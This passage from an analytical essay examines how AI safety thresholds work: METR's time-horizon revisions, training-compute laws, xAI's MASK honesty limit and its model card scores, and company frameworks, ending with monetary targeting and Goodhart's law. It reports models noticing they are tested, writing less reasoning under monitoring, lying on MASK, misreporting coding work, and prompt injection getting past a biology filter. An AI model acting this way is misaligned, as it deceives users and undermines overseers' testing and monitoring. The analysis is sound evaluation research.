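METR has proposed a measure that includes cost, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the humans only below that budget. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

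This makes clear which budget a score refers to but introduces another source of drift. METR assumes in its estimate that human labour costs $150 an hour. If wages rose or the price of running a model fell, the model's expenditure horizon would rise even though its abilities had not changed. That would be the right result for someone deciding whether to replace workers with an agent, but a regulator using the figure as a trigger threshold would need to know how much of the rise came from wages and prices.

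### METR's revisions of its time horizon

Changes to the tasks can alter a whole series of past results. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR pays experts to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

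In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of the measure, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. These changes raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Many of the changed or removed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source system developed by AISI. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these seven.

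| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon would have fallen below a three-hour trigger threshold before the revision and above it afterwards. The relative gap between models changed even more, with GPT-5's horizon going from about 16 times that of the later GPT-4 version to about 59 times.

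METR ran some models under every combination of old and new tasks and software, so readers can see where the changes came from. For o3, the new software lowered the estimate from 94 to 78 minutes on the old tasks but made little difference on the new ones (116 and 119 minutes). The new tasks raised the estimate with either software. METR concludes that the tasks and random variation between runs account for most of the changes. However, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old tasks with the old software, probably because that software's scaffold suited the two models slightly better.

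Recent models' estimated horizons rose and older models' fell, so progress appeared to speed up. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new tasks an improvement but acknowledges that they probably measure a slightly different quantity. It also notes that the new doubling time is within the old margin of error, but that this is less reassuring than it sounds because the margin allows for a completely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were unchanged.

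The doubling time for the longer trend, since 2019, stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not retested the earliest models and used their old estimates in both versions. Some older models are no longer available to the public, and others would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. If an evaluator waits too long to link two versions of a test, it may have no old models left to run.

Another revision followed within weeks, after METR (2026) found a mistake in its use of regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave GPT-5's horizon as 3 hours. An FAQ answer on METR's page about the measure still uses the original estimate of about 2 hours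 and 17 minutes.

Revisions to a test have larger effects as models approach the limit of what it can measure. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. An estimate that uncertain can't show whether a model has reached a one-day threshold. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, METR was reporting that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

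The human times are another weak point, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis under different assumptions about these times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of progress is therefore a more robust result than any one model's horizon, but thresholds apply to individual models.

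Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI hardly changed. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A policymaker who set a threshold at ten times the current best model's horizon would allow much more progress if that horizon were 30 minutes than if it were 3.

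Requiring 99% reliability would make time horizons depend more on the quality of the test than on the models. METR (2026) points out that if 2% of tasks were broken, every model would have a 99% time horizon of zero.

Epoch AI's overall index of model ability separately lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. This avoids some of the confusion about which version a score came from.

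### Legal thresholds for training compute

Some laws classify AI models by the amount of computation used to train them instead of by benchmark scores. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, manage serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators used these computation thresholds as proxies for a model's ability to do harm, which they could not measure directly.

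Developers can achieve more with the same number of operations over time, even though the definition of the count stays the same. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the 8-month rate, matching a model that needed 10²⁵ operations would take only about 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later, well below the European threshold. The plausible range implies a reduction of between 3 and 28 times over those two years, so this estimate alone is too uncertain to set a reliable schedule for lowering the threshold.

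Their estimate concerns how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to dangerous abilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training before testing and found that benchmark scores can also exaggerate gains in efficiency.

Test-time compute weakens the link further. Both laws count the computation used to train a model and to improve it afterwards, but not the computation used when users run it. Two models trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations both fall below the European threshold, even if one gains nothing from longer reasoning and the other becomes far more capable when it can use several million tokens. AISI's results show how large that gain can be.

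A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As companies build larger data centres, more developers use over 10²⁵ operations to train a model, including some whose models are well behind the best. A threshold meant for the few most advanced systems then covers ordinary products. An efficiently trained model may also fall below the threshold despite being more capable than any that existed when the law was passed.

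The EU allowed for some of this by letting the Commission amend the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The Act specifically mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks in question. California's procedure is slower. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

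Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue for keeping compute as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and using other evidence to choose their safeguards. Compute has real advantages over a benchmark score as a trigger, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it at least roughly, and poor elicitation during testing can't lower it. These advantages justify using compute to decide which developers must run thorough tests, provided that regulators can also examine models below the threshold, but a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations isn't evidence enough to treat a model as safe.

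### Models that suspect a test

A safety test is informative only if a model behaves in it much as it would in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, found that several properties that help people oversee AI models were weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs of one pre-release test whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

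AISI had already called models' ability to recognise evaluations an important limitation of its tests, because a model that recognises one may change its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception by AI models, warns that the problem becomes harder to detect as models become more capable.

A test's overall failure rate can understate how often a model fails when it does not suspect it is being tested. If the overall rate is F and the model suspects a test in a share s of runs, the failure rate in the remaining runs can be as high as F/(1 − s). It reaches that maximum if the model never fails when it is suspicious. For a published failure rate of 1%, the maximum is 1.4% if the model is suspicious in 29% of runs and 25% if it is suspicious in 96%.

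The 29% figure is for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic and AISI used different tests, so the two percentages can't be compared to measure how fast suspicion is growing.

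A perfect result has the same weakness. If a model never fails in 1,000 independent runs, a tester can normally be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model treated 960 of those runs as possible tests and the tester discards them, the remaining 40 runs only support a limit of about 7%. Doing ten times as many runs would lower the limit to about 0.7%, but would cost ten times as much.

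These are worst cases, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. The tester could compare failure rates between runs where the model suspects a test and runs where it doesn't, but the comparison might mislead, since crude or extreme scenarios may both raise suspicion and make failure more likely. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the tester would then put the run in the wrong group.

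A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts test results less if it is equally common in real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 25% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of both test runs and real tasks, its failure rate is 1% in both. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs but only 10% of real tasks, its failure rate is 1% in testing and 22.5% in use. A developer therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test both before and after release. Without both figures, the model could meet a 1% acceptance threshold in either case.

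The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing permission at intervals. Evidence from real use would help to show whether a low failure rate in testing had carried over. But that evidence depends on monitors that can recognise misconduct, and AISI's December report suggests that recognising it is becoming harder as well.

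## Safety thresholds in company frameworks

Between August 2025 and June 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a published rule that a model could be released only if it lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The company also published an early draft of the rule, its Grok models' scores and a later framework without the numerical threshold, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did.

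### Four versions of xAI's limit

xAI issued a draft safety framework in February 2025. The draft applied only to models that the company had not yet begun to develop, and its thresholds were placeholders. For MASK, xAI proposed a lying rate below "X%", with 50% as an example, and gave no reason for that figure. It listed reference scores for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as the average score of expert virologists, but none for MASK. A reader could not tell whether 50% was strict or lenient.

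The draft also had four placeholder limits based on a model's apparent preferences, such as whether it valued gaining power and whether it would resist changes to its values. xAI promised an updated version within three months and released it after about six.

In its full framework, dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK one of its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". The only other numerical criterion was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. xAI removed the draft's four limits on preferences and a sentence under which safeguards were adequate only if a model's scores were within the stated thresholds. The August text says only that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results. Both versions allow for releasing a model if its expected benefits outweigh the risks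 identified by a benchmark, for example if it helps defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers.

xAI had already released Grok 4 by then, without a system card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It published the card on the same date as the framework, with a MASK dishonesty rate of 43%, so it already had a passing score when it announced the 50% limit. xAI probably did not choose 50% to fit that score, since the figure was already in the February draft, but Grok 4 did not have to meet a published limit before its release.

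In December 2025, xAI (2025) reissued the framework to comply with California's new law on advanced AI and kept both numbers. The next version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, omits them. In it, xAI (2026) promises to review "risk tiers" and allow a safety margin, and says the final decision will reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The June framework is more demanding in some ways. It requires a full risk assessment of the company's most advanced models at least once a year, makes evaluation a precondition of public release, and drops the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark result. But it contains no score that an outsider could compare with a model's result, and xAI doesn't explain in the framework why it removed the numbers. The documents don't establish the reason. One possibility is legal caution, because a company that presents its framework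 as compliance with a law takes a risk by including any number it might miss. Another is that xAI moved to judgement because it sincerely thought the old tests were poor.

### How MASK scores honesty

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is designed to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that makes a false statement by mistake is inaccurate but not dishonest, so the tester has to find out the model's beliefs and compare its statements with them.

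xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sets out the procedure, which uses 1,000 questions. The tester first places the model in a scenario where lying would be advantageous and records its response. The tester then asks about the same fact in a separate scenario to establish the model's belief, and compares the two. The response counts as a lie if the model's belief is consistent and the response explicitly contradicts it.

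For example, a scenario might cast the model as a toymaker's press officer and have a journalist ask whether the company has ever recalled a product. The model has lied if it denies a recall but says there was one when asked neutrally in a separate scenario. Declining to comment does not count as a lie. A denial does not count either if the model answers the neutral questions about the recall inconsistently, because it then has no settled belief to contradict.

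The published rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions, including those on which the model has no consistent belief. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts 430 of them. Its published rate is 43%, although it lied on 54% of the questions where it could have. A second model that lies just as often when it can, but has consistent beliefs on 950 questions, would have a published rate of 51% and exceed xAI's limit only because its beliefs are more consistent.

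### Scores against the limit

The table gives the headline MASK results from seven of xAI's model cards, with rates as percentages.

| Model and setting | Date of card | Version of test | Dishonesty rate | Below the 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | Original | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | Original | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | Original | 47% | Yes |
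| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | Original | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | Original | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | Original | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Modified | 27% | Yes, on a different test |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | Limit withdrawn |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | Limit withdrawn |

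Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, exceeded the 50% limit by almost 22 points six days after the date on the framework, and xAI released it anyway. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) says the result raises no serious concerns because the model is meant for coding and few people are likely to use it as a general assistant. Yet the card also says that xAI ran the tests because customers can use the model for general chat. The card doesn't mention the limit, and xAI did not invoke the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark result, which might have covered a coding tool.

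xAI's explanation for the high rate is that safety training may have contributed. The company had taught the model to answer every request that did not show a clear intention to do something prohibited. Such training discourages needless refusals, but it may also make a model more willing to write a falsehood when a scenario calls for one. If xAI is right, work on one safety measure made the result on another worse.

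Grok 4 Fast can reason before it answers or skip reasoning to save time. It met the limit with reasoning, at 47%, but exceeded it without reasoning, at 63%. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also reports that these rates fell to 21% and 54% respectively when testers added a short instruction to be truthful and to "briefly remind the user of the truth" if asked to present incorrect information.

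One model therefore had four dishonesty rates, two on each side of the limit. The framework did not specify which mode or instructions to test. It did state that xAI's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, includes an instruction not to deceive users. But the Grok 4 Fast card says the prompt in use contained no explicit instruction of this kind. Another passage in the same card, almost identical to one in the Grok 4 card, implies that it did. For applications where truthfulness matters most, xAI advised developers to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

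Grok 4.1 passed in both modes, but by only one point with reasoning. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true lying rate of exactly 50% would score 49% or lower about 27% of the time. The reasoning result is therefore weak evidence that Grok 4.1 would lie less than half the time on new, similar questions.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that the company trained this model to be honest and that the training reduced lying. It gives no rate from before the training, so readers cannot see the size of the effect, and both of Grok 4.1's rates are higher than Grok 4's 43%. Its sycophancy rate, which measures how far misleading suggestions from a user lower the model's accuracy, rose from Grok 4's 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. The framework named sycophancy as a concern but set no limit on it.

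### Changes to the test

The rates in the table start to fall sharply when the test changes. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on "a modified version of the MASK dataset" but does not describe the modification. The card lists this rate beside 43% for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had published for the original test. xAI concludes that the new model is significantly more honest, possibly because it follows instructions better.

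Grok 4.20 may well have improved. During training, xAI had another model judge how badly it was behaving and lowered its reward accordingly, sometimes in situations designed to bring out the bad behaviour. But if the modification alone would have lowered Grok 4's rate by 16 points, the two models would be equally honest. Running Grok 4 on the modified test would have shown whether the model or the test accounted for the drop, and would have taken little extra work.

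Better instruction-following can also make a model easier to misuse. The same card reports an automated audit in which system prompts encouraged misuse. Grok 4 complied in 16% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 32%. xAI attributes the increase to better obedience to system prompts. If that also explains the fall on MASK, the lower rate depends partly on the instructions the model was given, and a customer with different instructions might not see the benefit.

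Musk's company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. This was eight days after the framework without numbers took effect. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 introduces MASK-Rectified, a version of MASK with different grading. A response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role rather than stating a genuine belief. The reported rate was 0.67%, which the card describes as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

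There is a good argument for the change. xAI defines a lie as a knowingly false statement intended to be received as true. A model that writes a villain's speech is not lying by that definition, but the original grading might have counted some such performances as dishonest. Removing them would make the score a closer measure of lying.

However, the pressure to lie in a MASK scenario can come from the role itself, as with the toymaker's press officer. A grader that excuses role-play has to decide whether the model is acting or deceiving someone on its employer's behalf, though the journalist receives the same false denial either way. A lenient grader could excuse much of the behaviour that MASK was built to detect. The card includes no examples or count of excused responses.

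It also omits the number of test items. A single pass over 1,000 questions cannot produce a rate of 0.67%, because six lies would give 0.6% and seven 0.7%. xAI must have used a different number of questions or combined several passes.

Another test in the Grok 4.5 card suggests caution about reading 0.67% as a general measure of honesty. FalseClaimBench, which xAI built itself, checks whether a coding agent's account of its work matches what it did, for example whether it made an edit that it claims to have made. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, so 16% of its accounts were not fully true. Some of these may have been honest mistakes, which MASK tries to exclude. But a customer who relies on a coding agent's reports would learn more from the 16% than from the 0.67%. (The other two models in the comparison did worse, at 59% and 38%.)

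xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 gives a MASK-Rectified rate of 1.90%, nearly three times the rate for Grok 4.5. Had xAI kept the 50% limit and applied it to this version, a model could have lied more than 25 times as often as Grok 4.6 and still passed. A limit chosen for one version of a test needs a new value when the grading changes.

xAI revised the Grok 4.6 card five days after the date on it. The changelog lists MASK among four tests with corrected results but does not give the old figures or explain the error. The error was probably not in Grok 4.5's MASK rate, since it is 0.67% in the revised card, the July card and an earlier version, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*.

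Other figures in the cards are plainly unreliable. Grok 4.5's score on DeepSearchQA, a search test, is 38.4% in its own card and 85.3% in the Grok 4.6 card. The July figures for that test are identical to those for an unrelated database test in the same card, which suggests a copying mistake. If a release depended on one of these numbers, someone outside the company would need to check it.

### Whether xAI trained towards the limit

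Four of the six headline results on the original test fall between 43% and 49%, just below the limit. Such a cluster would appear if a developer trained its models only until they passed, but also if its models were closely related and lied at similar rates. Six results from four models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Two xAI models missed the limit, with published rates of 63% and 71.9%. xAI released both and renewed the limit in December without comment. This suggests that the limit did not put strong pressure on xAI, because a company has little reason to train towards a threshold it can miss without apparent consequences.

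The later fall is no better as evidence, because xAI changed the test, its training methods and the models at the same time. xAI says it trained against deception, but a company that cared only about honesty would do the same, so this doesn't show that xAI aimed at the benchmark. The difference between training for honesty and training for the benchmark matters because, in the Anthropic experiments described earlier, training on situations that resembled a safety test improved the test result without a matching improvement elsewhere.

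Testers could check whether Grok's honesty had improved by writing new scenarios with a different kind of pressure to lie, then running Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.5 on them under identical instructions. Running the same models on all three versions of MASK would show how much of the fall in MASK scores came from the grading. Neither test would show what xAI intended, but that matters less to a buyer or regulator than how the models behave.

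### The choice of test and the value of a number

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, criticised the limit about two weeks after xAI announced it. He wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", which is the risk that an AI system with harmful aims causes a disaster. When he reposted the essay a week later, he added that xAI had not replied.

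His criticism is largely right. xAI used the limit as its only numerical criterion for loss of control, which covers models that evade human oversight or act against their developers. MASK tests whether a model will state a falsehood when a scenario rewards doing so. A model could pass and still sabotage its developer's work, or fail because it writes misleading advertisements on request. The limits that xAI dropped from its draft, on power-seeking and resistance to modification, were more directly related to that risk, although tests of a model's preferences also have validity problems. xAI also acknowledged in the framework that a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

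"Almost nothing" may go slightly too far. A model that readily lies under pressure would be harder to supervise, because people partly depend on its account of what it has done. That is a reason to include honesty among several measures, but not to rely on it alone. Even if MASK were the right test, a model that lied on 49% of the questions would meet the criterion.

The numeric limit still had the advantage that outsiders could check it. MASK is a public benchmark and xAI reported its results under the same name as the limit, so anyone who read the two documents could see that the score of 71.9% exceeded the 50% limit. Under the June 2026 wording, xAI could have weighed the same score against the model's intended use and found the risk acceptable. An outsider might have disagreed with that judgement, but could not have shown that xAI had broken a rule.

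Exposing the breach was not enough to enforce the limit, though. xAI kept selling Grok Code Fast 1 and within a month released another model with a mode that did not meet the limit. The framework let employees report breaches anonymously, but it gave no outside body the power to stop a release.

xAI's other limit shows that a number alone does not make a rule checkable. The company developed its set of restricted biology and chemistry queries privately with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and none of the cards reports an answer rate explicitly against the 1-in-20 limit. The closest figures are in the Grok 4.1 card, for a filter that is supposed to block such queries before the model answers. The filter missed 3% of the biology queries and none of the chemistry queries. When testers added prompt injection, which uses hidden or misleading instructions to get past a safeguard, it missed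 20% and 12%.

The framework left it unclear whether those results met the limit. If the limit covered only direct queries, the filter alone was enough to meet it. If it also covered attacks, the filter missed up to four times as many queries as the limit allowed, though the model might have refused some of those. The Grok 4.20 card, published while the limit was still in force, states that the filter blocks almost all direct requests of this kind but gives no figure.

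The Grok 4.1 card also corrects a mistake in xAI's earlier refusal tests, which covered a broader range of crimes. xAI had described those tests as multilingual but had used only the English prompts. Earlier models had appeared to answer 0% of harmful requests. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without. Correcting the test caused some or all of that rise, and a developer that had promised to stay below 5% on it would have gone from passing easily to failing.

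### Thresholds written as descriptions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly use trigger thresholds, which they define mainly by what a model could help someone do. Benchmark scores are part of the evidence, but a person has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

A model reaches OpenAI's High capability level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of the model, could do this, but it decided to treat the model as High capability and activated the associated safeguards.

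This was a precautionary use of judgement. A strict numerical trigger would have required no safeguards until a score reached the threshold, even if the testers suspected that the test was missing something. xAI used its judgement in the other direction when it released Grok Code Fast 1 despite a failing score. Discretion allows both decisions, so its value depends heavily on who exercises it and what they stand to gain.

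A threshold written as a description is also hard to test. Suppose 4 of 40 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure without an AI model, and 10 of another 40 complete it with the model's help. Chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small. Even if a larger trial confirmed that the model raised the success rate from 10% to 25%, the testers would still have to decide whether this help was "meaningful" and whether the stand-in was close enough to the real procedure.

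Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks, also describes dangerous capabilities in words. One of its thresholds has covered models that could substantially help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to pause. A threshold's meaning includes the consequence of crossing it, so a change like this can weaken a threshold even if the description of the capability stays the same.

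Anthropic has also used an earlier model as a reference point. One of its commitments applies to "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5’s capabilities", according to a changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The entry corrects the card's omission of the word "frontier", which restricts the commitment to the most advanced models. As in the ImageNet example earlier, a reference model avoids some of the problems with fixed scores. But a new model may be better at programming and worse at biology, and someone must then decide whether it exceeds the old one.

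Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company uses tests as early warnings that a model may be approaching one of these levels. Even a crude test can be useful if it prompts a closer look well before the model reaches that level. The developer still has an incentive to put little effort into drawing out the model's full capabilities during testing.

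Thresholds that describe a dangerous capability are harder to game with a narrow trick than a fixed score is. Training a model on the answers to one biology test does not change whether it could help a novice build a weapon. However, outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has applied its description consistently from one model to the next.

### Biology tests that stopped distinguishing models

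xAI's biology tests are a documented case in which scores approached their ceiling and the company's judgement took over. One of them, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biological knowledge. Another, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. The February 2025 draft suggested maximum scores of 65% on WMDP-Bio and 15% on VCT as examples. GPT-4 had already scored 82.2% on WMDP-Bio, so xAI may have meant the limits to apply with safeguards in place, when a model would refuse many of the questions.

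The August framework kept both tests but dropped the proposed limits, and xAI then reported scores with the safeguards removed. On WMDP-Bio, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 both scored 87%, Grok 4.20 91%, Grok 4.5 90.9% and Grok 4.6 90.0%. The human baseline in xAI's cards is 61%. The models' WMDP-Bio scores hardly changed over a year in which they improved greatly at other work, so the test could no longer show whether a new model was more dangerous than the last.

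VCT scores have more room to rise, but models had long since passed the expert average of 22.1%. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, about three times that average. On BixBench, a computational biology test that xAI treats as a sign of general scientific ability, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both scored 93.8%.

xAI nevertheless classed both models as below its safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. In the Grok 4.6 card, it refers readers to the June 2026 framework for the thresholds, but that document contains no numerical ones. The company's conclusion was that the models would give limited practical help to someone who already had training.

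The published scores can't show that xAI's models were below a threshold when nobody outside the company knows where the threshold is. That conclusion may still be correct, since answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it, and xAI's filters and refusal training are meant to keep the knowledge from people who would misuse it. A trial with novices would be better evidence, though slower and more expensive. If xAI relied on expert judgement instead, it could have published the experts' reasons and the finding that would have changed their minds.

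### A release that OpenAI held back

A company can withhold a model for failing standards it has not published. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

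Earlier that month, OpenAI had warned against relying too much on clean results from such tests. A changelog entry for the previous model in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and advises readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, signs that the model recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring. A company that takes this view has reason to let staff stop a release even when the model passes every numerical test.

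The GPT-6.1 decision is stronger evidence of restraint than anything in a framework, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market. OpenAI acted on standards that outsiders could not inspect, whereas xAI released a model that missed its own precise, public limit. These two cases can't show which kind of rule works better, since the companies may differ in how much they care about the result. The public account of GPT-6.1 included no score or cut-off, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether OpenAI's earlier releases would have met the same standard.

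## Money-supply targets and the breakdown of the statistics behind them

Central banks published numerical targets decades before AI companies did. In the 1970s, several announced targets for money-supply growth because money had moved with incomes and prices in the past. That relationship then broke down in country after country. In Britain, it broke down before the government had announced any target, which complicates the usual reading of Goodhart's law.

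### Why money looked like a good target

The argument for targeting money starts from an equation that is true by definition:

MV = PY

In the equation MV = PY, M is the quantity of money, P is the price level and Y is the economy's real output over a year. V is velocity, the number of times the average pound is spent on that output in a year. Economists calculate V by dividing total income in cash terms, PY, by M, so the two sides always match. The equation is useful to a central bank only if the bank can predict V.

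Suppose the velocity of money, V, is constant and output grows by 2% a year. Money growth of 6% then brings inflation of about 4%. If V unexpectedly rises by 5%, the same money growth brings inflation of about 9%, even though the central bank has hit its target exactly.

Fforde's *Setting monetary objectives*, a 1982 account from inside the Bank of England, gives another reason for monitoring the money supply. When inflation is high and erratic, interest rates are a poor guide to how tight policy is. A rate of 12% is tight if prices are rising by 5% a year but loose if they are rising by 20%.

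Britain had several measures of money. M1 was cash and deposits that people could withdraw on demand. M3 also included time deposits, which pay interest, and deposits in foreign currencies. Sterling M3, the measure the government later targeted, left out the foreign-currency deposits.

### The equations that failed after 1971

To find out whether velocity was predictable, researchers estimated how much money people and companies would want to hold at given levels of income, prices and interest rates. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Price, 1972) noted that earlier equations all fitted the data closely but gave considerably different estimates of the size of each effect. Price still thought his own equations were accurate enough to guide policy.

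According to Fforde, such results had already encouraged the authorities to rely less on direct controls. The equations implied that modest changes in interest rates could control M3, so limits on bank lending seemed unnecessary. In September 1971 a reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished those limits and ended the main banks' agreement on the interest rates they offered.

Three years later, Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, tested what had become of the old relationship. The basic equation for desired money holdings, M*, was

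ln M* = a + b ln Y + ln P + c ln(1 + r).

Here Y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on other assets, such as government bonds. The coefficient b is the percentage by which desired holdings rise when income rises by 1%, and c should be negative, because higher rates on other assets make money less attractive. Hacche assumed that each quarter people close a fixed share of the gap between their actual and desired holdings, estimated at about 36% for M3.

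Hacche fitted the equations to data from late 1963 to September 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The M3 equation underpredicted growth in nine of the ten, and in eight of those by more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for companies' M3 holdings missed by more than 11% in a single quarter. The M1 equation did much better, missing by more than two standard errors only twice. Over the whole period M1 grew by about 20%, M3 by about 75%, and companies' holdings of M3 roughly doubled.

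The difference between M1 and M3 suggests that the reform was a cause, because it let the big banks compete for large interest-bearing deposits, which are in M3 but not in M1. Certificates of deposit, a tradable form of large deposit, rose from about £420 million in September 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. At times a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. If it paid 11% on an overdraft and earned 12% on the deposit, each £1 million borrowed brought in £10,000 a year and added £1 million to M3 without anyone spending the money.

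Hacche tested this explanation by adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the M3 equation. The rate had a significant effect, but the estimated long-run effect of income also doubled, from about 0.5 to 1. Hacche concluded that the added rate could not account for all the errors. The test was also lenient, because Hacche tried four versions of the rate and chose among them partly by how well they forecast the remaining five quarters.

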